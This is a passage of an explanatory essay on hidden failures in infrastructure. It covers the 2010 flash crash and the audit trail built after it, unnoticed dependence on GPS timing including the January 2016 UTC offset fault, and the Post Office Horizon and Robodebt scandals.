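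In a second account, Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whom much of the public blamed, did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders usually take the last contracts available at a price just before the price moves. On a calm day this costs slower traders a little, but when prices are falling steeply it speeds up the fall. On the three days before the crash, high-frequency traders bought while prices rose and sold while prices fell, and this pattern showed almost no significant change during the 13 minutes of falling prices. It changed in the recovery, when they reduced their holdings as prices rose. Their steady behaviour during the fall fits the idea of a failure without a malfunction. The staff report based its account of the trigger partly on an early version of the same paper, so the paper is less of an independent confirmation than it looks. Other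 researchers cannot easily check either document because the data are confidential and the CFTC later closed them to academics.

Others blame the fragmentation of the stock market. When a share price moved too fast, the NYSE slowed trading in that share to let buyers gather, but the other exchanges did not, and orders could go to them instead. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, as saying that these differences in exchanges' rules made the disruption worse. The E-Mini supports this view, because it traded in one place, where a single pause stopped all trading in it, and it never sold for a cent, as some shares did. But fragmentation cannot explain why the E-Mini itself fell. The question is open again because the SEC proposed in June 2026 to scrap the rule against trading on one exchange at a worse price than another offers, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes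 Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) reports.

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal counts against Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. According to Encyclopedia.pub, he was accused of placing orders for thousands of E-Minis shortly before the crash while planning to cancel them. This practice, known as spoofing, makes other traders believe that there is more selling or buying to come than there is. Sarao pleaded guilty to two counts in 2016. His orders may well have added to the pressure on the price, but prosecutors accused him of doing the same on many other days when the market did not crash, so he seems to have been a contributor at most.

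Navinder Sarao's case also shows that good records don't guarantee that investigators will identify a spoofer. He had traded on the platform with the best records, but the staff report's account of the crash did not mention one. Kirilenko and colleagues worked from a list of completed trades, which omits orders cancelled before they are filled.

In *Crash Cart*, his statement on the staff report, the regulator Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit". He was probably right, because the accounts mostly describe different parts of one chain of events and differ mainly over which part was to blame.

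### Ways to stop the market

The first fix, introduced in June 2010, weeks after the crash, required all American exchanges to pause trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. This closed the gap left when the NYSE slowed trading alone, but the pause came only after the bad trades had happened. Price bands, which the exchanges introduced from 2013, prevent such trades. For most large companies, nobody can trade a share at more than 5 per cent above or below its average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

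The stock market already had a market-wide circuit breaker, but prices did not fall far enough on 6 May to trip it. Regulators later lowered its first threshold to a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. The flash crash would have crossed that threshold. The revised breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010, before the crash, though people often count it among these repairs. The rule was a response to "naked access", in which brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them. It makes each firm's own orders safer, and Knight broke it in 2012. It would have done little on 6 May, because the big sale was in futures, which the rule does not cover. The customer also intended the sale, so a check for mistakes would not have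 stopped it.

Later events suggest that the bands deal well with the problem they were built for and less well with new combinations of events. On 24 August 2015, share prices fell sharply at the opening, and the prices of many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, diverged from the value of their holdings. The bands, which were designed for one share at a time, paused trading more than a thousand times that morning. Traders keep a fund's price in line by comparing it with the prices of the shares it holds, and they could not do this while the fund or some of those shares were paused.

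The bands are also a shared dependency. In June 2024 a fault in the system that publishes them halted trading in dozens of shares, and Berkshire Hathaway briefly appeared to have lost more than 99 per cent of its value.

A committee that advised both American regulators found that CME's five-second pause had worked well on 6 May. It also said that five seconds might be too short if a crash coincided with important news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. There was no hidden disaster behind the crash on 6 May, so a brief pause was enough to bring buyers back.

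### The Consolidated Audit Trail

To make the market visible, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash. The CAT would be a single record of every order in American shares and share options, from when a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. It became a legal requirement in 2012, the SEC approved the exchanges' plan for it in 2016, and the exchanges reported it complete in July 2024.

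By then the CAT had become much bigger than planned. The 2016 plan was for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but it took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had estimated that the CAT would cost about $56 million a year to run, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding model for the consolidated audit trail (CAT), mainly because the SEC had not properly justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the temporary replacement, which splits the cost of each transaction equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. To reduce costs, the SEC also let the exchanges keep data for less time and drop some processing and little-used functions, as XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions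 to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports. The budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data, but directly to the SEC or an organisation it appoints. The public can comment until 25 January 2027. In a letter to the committee that runs the CAT, published by Markets Media, SEC chairman Paul Atkins welcomed the savings so far but wrote that the CAT's costs, governance and funding needed further changes.

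Critics object to the CAT on privacy and security grounds as well as cost. The American Securities Association, a trade group, has called it a "honeypot" of investors' data that would attract hackers and government snooping. The SEC has since removed names, addresses and other personal details from it, so regulators who want to know who is behind an account still send requests to brokers through a system that dates from the 1980s. This is a reasonable trade-off, but it gives up some of the speed that a single record was meant to provide.

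The CAT would have shortened the reconstruction of what happened in shares on 6 May 2010, perhaps from months to weeks. It would not have shown anybody the crash in progress, because firms have until the next morning to report. It also doesn't cover futures, so it would have missed both the 75,000 contracts and Sarao's orders. The SEC calls it the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets, which is true of the markets the SEC oversees. But the crash spread through the link between futures and shares, and the two are still recorded separately.

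Putting such records in the right order also requires synchronized clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the November proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, and to check them before the market opens and again during the day. In the worst seconds of the flash crash, about 200 E-Minis traded every 50 milliseconds. If one firm's clock ran 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, both would comply, but the record could reverse the order of two trades almost a tenth of a second apart.

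## How did satellite timing become a dependence its users did not know about?

Most trading firms take the time for such clocks from navigation satellites. *Satellite-derived Time and Position* (2018), a review signed by Mark Walport and Chris Whitty, successive chief scientific advisers to the British government, calls the American Global Positioning System (GPS) the primary source of time in financial services. The European Union runs a similar system called Galileo, and Russia and China have their own. The review concluded that dependence on these satellites had grown much faster than awareness of it.

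### Four satellites, four unknowns

Each navigation satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time and its own position. Its radio signal takes about three nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to travel a metre, so a receiver can work out its distance from the satellite by timing the signal. But the receiver has only a cheap clock, and an error of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) makes the distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats the time as a fourth unknown, along with latitude, longitude and altitude. With signals from four satellites, only one combination of position and time fits all the measurements. A receiver bolted to a roof can ignore the position and serve as a clock.

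A satellite timing receiver costs tens of pounds and does the job of an atomic clock costing tens of thousands. In some mobile networks, phones and base stations take turns transmitting on the same frequency, and their timing has to match to within about 1.5 microseconds. Power companies measure voltage and current at distant substations thousands of times a second, and they can combine the readings only if the timestamps are accurate to a microsecond. Digital radio and television transmitters that share a frequency have to broadcast in sync. European rules due to take effect in January 2018 require some trading firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the international standard, which is 500 times stricter than the 50 milliseconds in an American proposal.

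### Receivers that nobody ordered

Michael Lombardi of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps official time in the United States, traces the spread of satellite timing to 1993, when the US Air Force declared GPS fully operational for civilians (*An Evaluation of Dependencies of Critical Infrastructure Timing Systems*, 2021). Manufacturers could then build precise timing into almost any instrument very cheaply and in a way "mostly transparent to users". A company could buy a transmitter or a network switch without knowing that it contained a satellite receiver.

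The Blackett review adds that manufacturers often built in a receiver to save the cost of a good internal clock. That equipment then depended on the satellite signal and had no good clock to fall back on if the signal failed. Buyers found it hard to learn how accurate the timing was, or how the equipment would react if someone interfered with the signal.

Users can also depend on satellite timing indirectly, through another supplier. Many computers get the time over the internet from servers that use the Network Time Protocol (NTP). These servers look like an alternative to satellites, but some of them get their own time from satellite receivers, which the review calls an "unseen dependence". Suppose a firm subscribes to two internet time services in case one fails. Its purchasing records list two suppliers and don't mention satellites, but if both suppliers get their time from GPS, the firm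 has only one source of time. Backups can also depend on satellites. The British ambulance services' reserve radio network relied on satellite timing, and in a jamming trial on a ship, the radar and gyrocompass gave warnings because both used GPS inputs.

The review suggests that users could easily find such links if every time signal came with a description of where it came from, but notes that these descriptions rarely exist and that systems rarely pass them on.

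Even a user who knows about the receiver may struggle to tell how much depends on it. Many applications get far more accuracy from satellites than they need, so a much less accurate clock could replace the signal. In other cases, as Lombardi points out, engineers wrote the specification around whatever accuracy GPS could provide. The specification then makes the satellites look indispensable, whether or not the task requires microsecond accuracy.

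### Six questions for each sector

The Blackett review asked the same six questions about each sector of Britain's critical infrastructure. It asked what the sector needed time and position data for and how accurate the data had to be, where the data came from, and which standards applied. It also asked what would happen if the data became inaccurate and how anyone would notice, what backups existed, and which future systems would use satellites.

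The answers varied by sector. Unlike American mobile operators, British operators had generally not put GPS receivers at their base stations, so the review rated telecoms' dependence as low but expected it to grow with 5G. In finance, past disruptions had cost little, and awareness of the risk was very low. National Grid, which runs Britain's electricity transmission network, had used satellite-controlled clocks for more than 15 years and had some experience of losing the signal. When that happened, it often had to send people to the affected substations to watch the equipment. If the signal were lost nationwide, staffing even the key sites would take several hours, and staffing all of them would be very difficult.

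This method depends on what people in each sector know, and operators cannot report receivers they are unaware of. The review accepts that even the most vigilant operators may not know the full extent of their reliance. It therefore recommends that operators also look for indirect dependence and report what they find to the government department responsible for their sector, and that the Cabinet Office assess the overall dependence. The Cabinet Office's assessment matters because many operators rely on satellite time and no single operator can see the full extent of that reliance.

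The review quotes an estimate by the consultancy London Economics that five days without satellite navigation and timing would cost Britain £5.2 billion. The firm's 2023 update put seven days at about £7.6 billion, which is only slightly more per day. An American study that Lombardi cites estimated the losses from timing separately. In that study, 30 days without GPS time would cost telecommunications between $5.5 billion and $14.2 billion and electric power at most $338 million, with no substantial loss in finance. All these figures are probably too low because economists can only count the uses they know about, although users who improvise well might reduce the real cost.

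### Holdover

A clock that follows the satellites also has its own oscillator, usually a quartz crystal or a small atomic clock, which the signal keeps correcting. Without the signal, the oscillator drifts. Holdover is how long the clock then stays accurate enough. To stay within a microsecond of the correct time for a day, an oscillator has to run at the right speed to about one part in 86 billion.

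Holdover, the time a clock stays accurate enough without a satellite signal, depends on the task as much as on the clock. National Grid's existing clocks typically drifted by two milliseconds in a couple of hours. At a steady rate, such a clock would take about an hour to drift by a millisecond, but less than four seconds to drift by a microsecond, the limit in the standard for new substations. A clock that drifts slowly at first might stay within that limit for a few minutes. A stricter standard can therefore make an organisation much more dependent on satellites even if its clocks stay the same.

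*GPS Critical Infrastructure*, an American briefing (Caverly, 2011), found that 15 of the country's 18 critical sectors used GPS timing and that it was essential in 11. The least robust clocks in communications could keep adequate time for about 24 hours after losing the signal, and those in electric power for about one hour. An engineer can look up or measure this period, called holdover, while the system is working, which makes it one of the few direct measures of how long an organisation can carry on without a system. But the Blackett review found that outside telecoms, many users of satellite time had no clear specification for it.

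### A correction dated May 2014

Holdover protects a clock when the signal disappears. In January 2016 the signal was there and was wrong.

GPS keeps its own time, which has run without a break since 1980. UTC occasionally gains a leap second to stay in line with the Earth's rotation, so the satellites broadcast a correction that receivers use to convert GPS time to UTC. *GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, describes the correction as the number of leap seconds (17 at the time), plus an offset (normally a few nanoseconds), plus a rate of drift multiplied by the time since a reference date. The reference date is normally about three days ahead when a satellite first broadcasts the correction, which is valid for six days.

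The trouble began when the Air Force removed its oldest GPS satellite from the constellation. This exposed a fault in the ground software, according to an Air Force statement in the trade magazine GPS World. At 23:26 UTC on 25 January, the first affected satellite began broadcasting a correction with a reference date of 11 May 2014. The drift rate was right for that day, but the offset was thousands of times too large. At midnight, a receiver using this correction would have made the following calculation, leaving out leap seconds.

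| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Offset | −13.696 microseconds |
| Time since the reference date | 625 days, or 54,000,000 seconds |
| Drift rate | 0.00000001243 microseconds per second |
| Drift over 625 days | +0.671 microseconds |
| Total error | −13.025 microseconds |

Receivers that left out the drift were wrong by 13.7 microseconds. This did not affect navigation, which uses GPS time without the correction. The error was well within the 100 microseconds that European trading rules allow, but 13 times the limit for the new substations.

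Operators normally send new data to each satellite about once a day, and these uploads spread the faulty correction to 15 satellites, half of those in service. Receivers could still have avoided it, because it had expired in May 2014 and everywhere on Earth at least one satellite in view was broadcasting a valid correction. Receivers that checked the date ignored the faulty correction, but it misled many thousands of clocks that relied on other receivers, according to *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017).

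Hundreds of alarms went off at two in the morning in the control centre of a British telecoms operator, and those that nobody acknowledged set off more. The network kept running because the operator had backup atomic clocks for holdover, but staff needed four days to clear the alarm logs and get services back to normal. Elsewhere, the error interrupted digital radio in Britain and digital television in Spain, and caused problems with emergency communications in the United States.

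These users quickly noticed that something was wrong but took longer to understand it, because a satellite fault looks at first like a fault in one's own equipment. GPS World quotes an account by Chronos, a British company that looks after timing equipment for customers in more than 50 countries. At one point the error seemed to have cleared, and the company's system forced the affected clocks out of holdover. Those clocks soon went back into holdover, along with dozens of others. Perhaps their receivers were getting valid corrections from some satellites and the faulty one from others.

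The Air Force squadron that operated GPS learned of the problem later than many of its users. Its own monitoring had not caught the error, and reports from users alerted it. The squadron confirmed the problem at 07:49 UTC, more than eight hours after it began and three minutes after the last of the 15 satellites had started to broadcast the faulty correction. The operators then stopped the uploads, found the cause and replaced the data on all 15 satellites between 11:43 and 13:11. The fault had lasted 13 hours and 45 minutes.

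The official measure of accuracy would not have revealed it either. The American government promises that the conversion to UTC will be accurate to within 40 nanoseconds 95 per cent of the time, measured over 30 days. The error can therefore be any size for 36 hours in that period. An error more than 300 times the limit could last half a day without breaking the promise, although a separate standard covers large errors that occur without warning.

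Kovach and colleagues, two of whom worked for an organisation that supports the GPS programme, correctly stress that receivers could have guarded against the error. They also recommend that operators check data before uploading it and monitor the results better. The paper acknowledges that a date check in the receiver would not catch a wrong offset with a plausible date.

### Faults that hardly anyone noticed

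Galileo had a longer failure in July 2019, when equipment in the control centres that calculate the satellites' time and orbits malfunctioned and the system was unusable for about a week. Few people noticed, mainly because phones and other receivers that used Galileo generally used GPS as well. But when the Blackett review appeared in 2018, almost all receivers in critical infrastructure used only GPS. The Galileo outage was therefore a good test of receivers that use several systems, but it provides little evidence of what would happen to a power grid or a mobile network if GPS failed for a week.

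Later the same year, short bursts of interference began to disrupt satellite signals over Europe, Greenland and Canada. Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys found strong bursts on 75 days between October 2019 and early 2026 (*Chasing Lightning*, 2026). The bursts typically lasted three to five seconds, and the worst cut the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of ten.

The evidence was already public, because scientific stations around the world record the strength of satellite signals every second and publish the data. A brief drop at one station means little, because local interference is common. A sensor in central London recorded between four and five incidents a day from 2013 to 2017, probably caused by drivers with illegal jammers. But on 9 June 2021, 58 stations registered a drop within the same second, including some in Finland, Italy and Greenland, and no transmitter on the ground or in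 an aircraft could have reached them all. Someone had to compare the stations' records to discover this, as with the separate order books in the flash crash.

The search for the source began almost by accident. According to *Russia Has Been Jamming GPS from Space Since 2019* (Goward, 2026), Todd Humphreys gave a talk in September 2024 about Chinese satellites' ability to imitate GPS signals. Press coverage of the talk prompted a researcher in Britain to call the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), an American organisation that campaigns for backups to GPS and whose president is Dana Goward.

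On 11 February 2026, receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim recorded the same 2.3 seconds of a burst. Clements and colleagues used the tiny differences in its arrival time to work out which satellites could have sent it. The only match above the horizon was Cosmos 2546, a Russian early-warning satellite. It was launched in May 2020, so it cannot have caused the first bursts. But on all 75 days, at least one satellite from the same group of six was high in the sky over every affected station, which makes the group the very probable source.

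Goward's headline calls this jamming, but Clements and colleagues leave open whether anyone meant to disrupt navigation. The bursts came mostly on weekdays and during working hours, which suggests that people were involved. A gap of a few seconds is well within the holdover of a decent clock, so most users of satellite time probably lost nothing and would have had little reason to investigate. A good fallback reduces the harm from a fault but can also hide the fault, unless the clock reports every switch to holdover and somebody reads the reports.

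### Ankara, and the state of the backups

Mobile networks have since provided an example of a fallback that failed without an alarm. RNTF's *Telecom relying just on GNSS disrupted* (2026) summarises measurements that Türk Telekom and the company Calnex presented from the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, when interference affected satellite signals. A base station that loses the satellite signals can take the time from the network, but it then has nothing to check that time against, so if the time is wrong, it cannot detect the error and keeps transmitting. It may then transmit while a neighbouring station, possibly another company's, is receiving. That company's customers can get bad service or none, even though its own clocks are right. Its engineers would presumably first look for a fault in their own network.

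An American government study warned in 2001 that GPS could not be the only source of precise time for certain critical uses. The leading alternative was eLoran, an improved version of a navigation system from the Second World War. Its signals come from powerful low-frequency transmitters on the ground, so they are much harder to drown out than the faint signals from GPS satellites 20,000 kilometres away. An expert panel recommended eLoran, but the United States switched off the old Loran stations in 2010. Hardly anyone still used them, and Lombardi knows of only one major telecoms company that had kept Loran as a backup. Companies have little reason to buy receivers for a signal that may soon disappear, so it attracts few users and governments have little reason to pay for it.

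One company had an eLoran receiver on trial during the anomaly of January 2016 and had no trouble at all. It was lucky, because GPS World reports that the British transmitter should have closed on 31 December. (The transmitter, at Anthorn in Cumbria, was still sending out time in 2018.)

Much of what has happened since consists of plans. In February 2020 an American presidential order demanded, within 180 days, a source of UTC that did not depend on satellites, but Lombardi wrote that month that no alternative had enough support to become part of critical timing systems. RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who spoke in October 2026 of "ground-based GPS" for military bases, without further details. Britain's new space strategy includes plans for resilient timing, according to RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), and RNTF's *RFI* (2026)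 reports that in November the government was asking for information about possible systems. RNTF's *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal for eLoran and three European Space Agency research projects. The Netherlands has gone further and is paying for a public time service that will work without GPS (van der Ceelen, *Even if satellites go down, the Netherlands will stay on time*, 2026).

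Much of this news comes from the RNTF, which asks its readers to lobby politicians for backups and has reason to present each disruption as a warning. Its central claim, that many users have no independent source of time, matches the findings of Lombardi and the Blackett review. The best choice of backup is less clear, since good atomic clocks or time sent over optical fibre may suit a power company or an exchange better than a national radio signal.

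### Clocks and decisions

Dependence on satellite timing escapes notice much as dependence on decision-making software does. The German banks that used PayPal's fraud filter were in much the same position as a firm whose internet time comes from GPS, because both relied on a critical part inside another company's service. Both systems worked so well that few users had reason to ask what they would do without them, and in each case one fault reached many organisations at once. The January 2016 correction also took effect in thousands of clocks without anybody approving it.

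But a wrong clock is much easier to detect. National laboratories keep their own atomic clocks, and NIST detected the anomaly by comparing GPS with them. Anyone with an independent clock can do the same, although they need a third clock to tell which of the two is wrong. There is no comparable standard for whether a customer is a sanctioned person or a claimant owes a debt, so someone has to examine the case, and two competent people may disagree.

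Fallbacks for clocks also differ from fallbacks for automated decisions. One accurate source of UTC can replace another without users noticing, whereas a bank that changes its screening software will probably block different customers. An engineer can state how fast a clock drifts, but there is no similar figure for how fast clerks forget how to assess a claim by hand. Methods that work for clocks, such as holdover specifications and comparison with a second source, may therefore be harder to apply to decisions.

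Few people also have a reason to defend a wrong time signal. The Air Force had no reason to insist that the 13-microsecond shift in UTC was real, and it acknowledged the error within weeks. By contrast, an organisation whose software has accused people of owing money may have strong reasons to insist that the software is right.

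## Does a failing system always become visible?

The British Post Office insisted for about twenty years that its Horizon accounting software was right, and Australian officials defended Robodebt's method of calculating debts for more than three years. Star and Ruhleder's idea that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks down fits these cases badly, because neither system stopped. Horizon kept producing daily accounts and Robodebt kept sending letters, but some of the figures were false.

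### Objections to the breakdown thesis

Brian Larkin cautions that some infrastructure is highly visible, drawing partly on work in Nigeria. British colonial officials there opened bridges and power stations with ceremonies to impress people. Robodebt was partly for show too. The government counted the expected savings in its budget, and in December 2016 a minister warned on television that people who owed money might go to prison. Australians who followed the news knew that the scheme existed, but few knew how it calculated a debt.

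In *Now You See It*, Young (2021) doubts that breakdowns teach people much about how infrastructure works. Young finds it more revealing to explain a working technology by the people who constantly maintain and repair it than by how well it was designed and built. A household in a power cut learns that it depends on the grid, but it will probably blame a faulty part and learn nothing about the crews who prevented similar cuts the month before. Young therefore recommends studying everyday maintenance instead of breakdowns.

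The geographers Stephen Graham and Nigel Thrift argued in 2007 that things are always falling apart and that repair never stops. In *Rethinking Repair*, Jackson builds on this idea and asks whether repairers know things about a technology that its designers and users don't. If they do, a system can look stable to everyone else because a few people keep fixing it.

Repair can also hide a fault. *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, by Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, introduces two studies of this. Kevin Carillon observed staff at a public broadcaster who kept its recommendation software running without dealing with the causes of its failures, which Carillon calls "patching". Marja Alastalo and Iiris Lehto studied a software robot that checked data for Finnish health centres. Staff kept helping the robot along, so it never quite broke, though it never quite worked either. A manager who looked only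 at the finished data could have thought the robot was doing the job alone.

For a failure to be recognized, someone must also have the standing to call it one. Ananny and Hudson (2025), in *Oops*, write that errors reveal "who has the power to diagnose" a breakdown, and that some people suffer from breakdowns more than others. Nobody doubted that something had gone wrong when a German bank halted PayPal's debits, but a shopkeeper who says that the accounts are wrong may meet more resistance.

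Given these objections, the claim that a failing system always becomes visible is most defensible for outages. Anyone can notice a blank screen, but a person needs another source to tell that a displayed number is wrong.

### How a Horizon branch came up short

Most British post offices are small businesses whose owners, known as subpostmasters, work under contract to the Post Office. Horizon was installed in their branches between about September 1999 and early 2002. It recorded each sale and payment and worked out how much cash a branch should hold. If staff counted less cash than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall.

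Suppose a clerk moves £1,000 from one till to another. The transfer does not appear on the second till's screen, so the clerk enters it again at a neighbouring terminal. Horizon later counts both entries and records £2,000 where there is only £1,000. The accounts then show a £1,000 shortfall, although no money has left the branch.

A fault of roughly this kind affected the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk and is the second entry in the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019). The first entry, the "receipts and payments mismatch", occurred mainly between August and October 2010, in the online version of Horizon that had just replaced the original. A branch's screen could show that its accounts balanced while the Post Office's central records showed a discrepancy, so the subpostmaster had no reason to complain yet. In meeting notes that came out years later, Post Office and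 Fujitsu staff warned that news of the bug could give branches "ammunition" to blame Horizon for other discrepancies. In October 2010, a jury convicted the subpostmaster Seema Misra of theft on the basis of Horizon figures.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that were not real. Fujitsu's support staff later corrected some of the errors, and could change a branch's records remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In answer to Jackson's question, the repairers here clearly did know more than the users. But their knowledge stayed in the support team's records, and every undisclosed correction removed evidence that a subpostmaster might have used.

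The same shortfall therefore looked like unexplained missing money to the subpostmaster and a likely theft to the Post Office's investigators, while a Fujitsu engineer might have recognised a bug.

### One branch at a time

Subpostmasters began to complain almost as soon as Horizon arrived. Many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else had such problems. Their contracts made them liable for losses, so reporting a shortfall also meant reporting a debt. Some paid from their savings. Others signed off figures they knew were wrong so they could open the next morning, and then faced charges of false accounting.

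Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £25,000, and he defended himself without a lawyer. He asked Anne Chambers, a witness from Fujitsu, about trouble he had heard of at another branch. She immediately recognised the branch as Callendar Square and agreed that Horizon had caused the problem there, but said there was no sign of it at Castleton's. The judge accepted this in January 2007, in a passage quoted in Post Office Scandal's *Ecce Chambers*. Castleton lost, and the legal costs bankrupted him.

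The judge's reasoning was more defensible than the result. An apparently knowledgeable witness had looked for a fault in Bridlington and found none, and the fault in Falkirk did not prove there was one. Still, Falkirk showed that Horizon could report a loss that had not occurred, which should have made the next unexplained loss less suspicious. If a hundred subpostmasters with clean records report similar losses after the same software arrives, theft is a poor explanation for all of them. But a judge hearing one case could not see that pattern, and the helpline also handled callers one at a time.

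The Post Office could have put the reports together, since it received the complaints, recorded the debts and brought most of the prosecutions in England and Wales. Elkington's *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* reports that courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, more than one a week. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon system could be wrong.

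The subpostmasters combined their cases themselves. They founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance in 2009, and about 555 of them went to court together and won in 2019. By mid-2025 the compensation schemes had about 10,000 eligible claimants, which gives an idea of how many complaints someone could have collected.

It is still partly unsettled who knew what, and when. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, has published only the first volume of the final report, which covers the harm to people and their compensation. The evidence for its finding about the Post Office's staff is left to later volumes. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that the other five volumes would appear together and were still some months away, partly because people the report criticises must have a chance to respond. In mid-November the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's website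 still listed only the first volume. In that volume, Williams also warns that the current version of Horizon may be less reliable than he had assumed.

### A presumption that computers work

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English law once required a party who relied on a computer's record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. It adopted the legal scholar Colin Tapper's view, which is close to the breakdown thesis, that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by people entering wrong data.

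Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working. But the defendant has to find that evidence first. A subpostmaster had the branch's own figures, but Fujitsu had the error logs and the engineers who could read them.

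How much the presumption contributed is disputed. The journalist Nick Wallis writes in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, to his knowledge, nobody quoted it in a subpostmaster's case. DIGIT reports that the government blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argues that a different rule would not stop a party from misleading a court. Both points have merit. The presumption probably mattered mostly because it meant the Post Office did not have to prove anything about Horizon unless a defendant already knew what to ask for.

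The old rule might not have saved anyone either. An expert witness who commented under Wallis's post recalls that a store detective at Marks & Spencer vouched for the computer in one famous case. Somebody at the Post Office would presumably have signed a similar statement about Horizon, much as Knight Capital's chief executive certified controls that did not exist.

The law has changed little so far. In early 2025 the ministry consulted on a reform that would cover accounting systems and fraud-detection software but exclude text messages and breathalyser readings, which appear in a very large number of cases. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed to the House of Lords that the presumption should end. Under her amendment, a court would have admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the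 amendment after the minister offered to pursue the matter through court rules (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In the same debate, Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter in which the minister described stricter requirements in France, Germany and India. He observed that those countries' criminal courts were still functioning.

Baroness Kidron asked how people would prove their case without access to the system that produced the evidence. The problem is older than Horizon. Parallel Parliament records Lord Beamish's account of Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program that ran from floppy disks and also contained errors. The first conviction based on Capture was on its way to the Court of Appeal. The defendant had died, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

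### Robodebt's averages

Horizon's errors came from bugs, whereas Robodebt worked as its designers intended. Australian unemployment benefit depends on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records from employers generally gave a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The software divided that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what people had declared.

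Suppose a woman earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. She truthfully reports no income while on benefit.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each benefit fortnight now includes $1,000 that she never earned. Under the 2016 rules, the first $104 of income did not affect the benefit, the next $150 reduced it by 50 cents in the dollar, and anything above that reduced it by 60 cents. An income of $1,000 therefore cut the payment by about $523, nearly all of what a single person received. Over 13 fortnights, the woman appears to owe about $6,800, although she owes nothing. Checking the yearly totals would not reveal the mistake, because they agree at $26,000.

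Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It is least reliable for people who move in and out of work, and they are also the most likely to claim unemployment benefit.

In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme described the human check that the scheme had removed. Before the scheme, compliance officers at the Department of Human Services selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They could ask employers for payslips, and mostly used averages as a last resort. Under the automated scheme, software sent the letters and the department stopped contacting employers. If a person did not reply, or confirmed the yearly total without giving fortnightly figures, the software could calculate a debt from the average without any officer looking at the case. At its height the scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week.

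As with the subpostmasters, the burden of proof shifted to the people affected. They had to find payslips up to several years old, though the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months.

The Commission's report also makes it possible to follow the main warnings.

| When | Who gave the warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services | Department of Human Services | The proposal went to Cabinet without the warning |
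| Early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer | The head of Human Services | The scheme continued |
| From March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal | Human Services, through rulings | The department did not appeal, and went on averaging |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz | Social Services | The department left the advice in draft |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government | It gave up debts based only on averages in November |

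These warnings mostly concerned the law. The lawyers objected that an average could not establish what a person had earned in a particular fortnight, which is also why the sums were wrong. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined the scheme in 2017 but did not rule on whether it was lawful. The Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. By the end, the scheme had raised unlawful debts of about $1.7 billion against more than 400,000 people.

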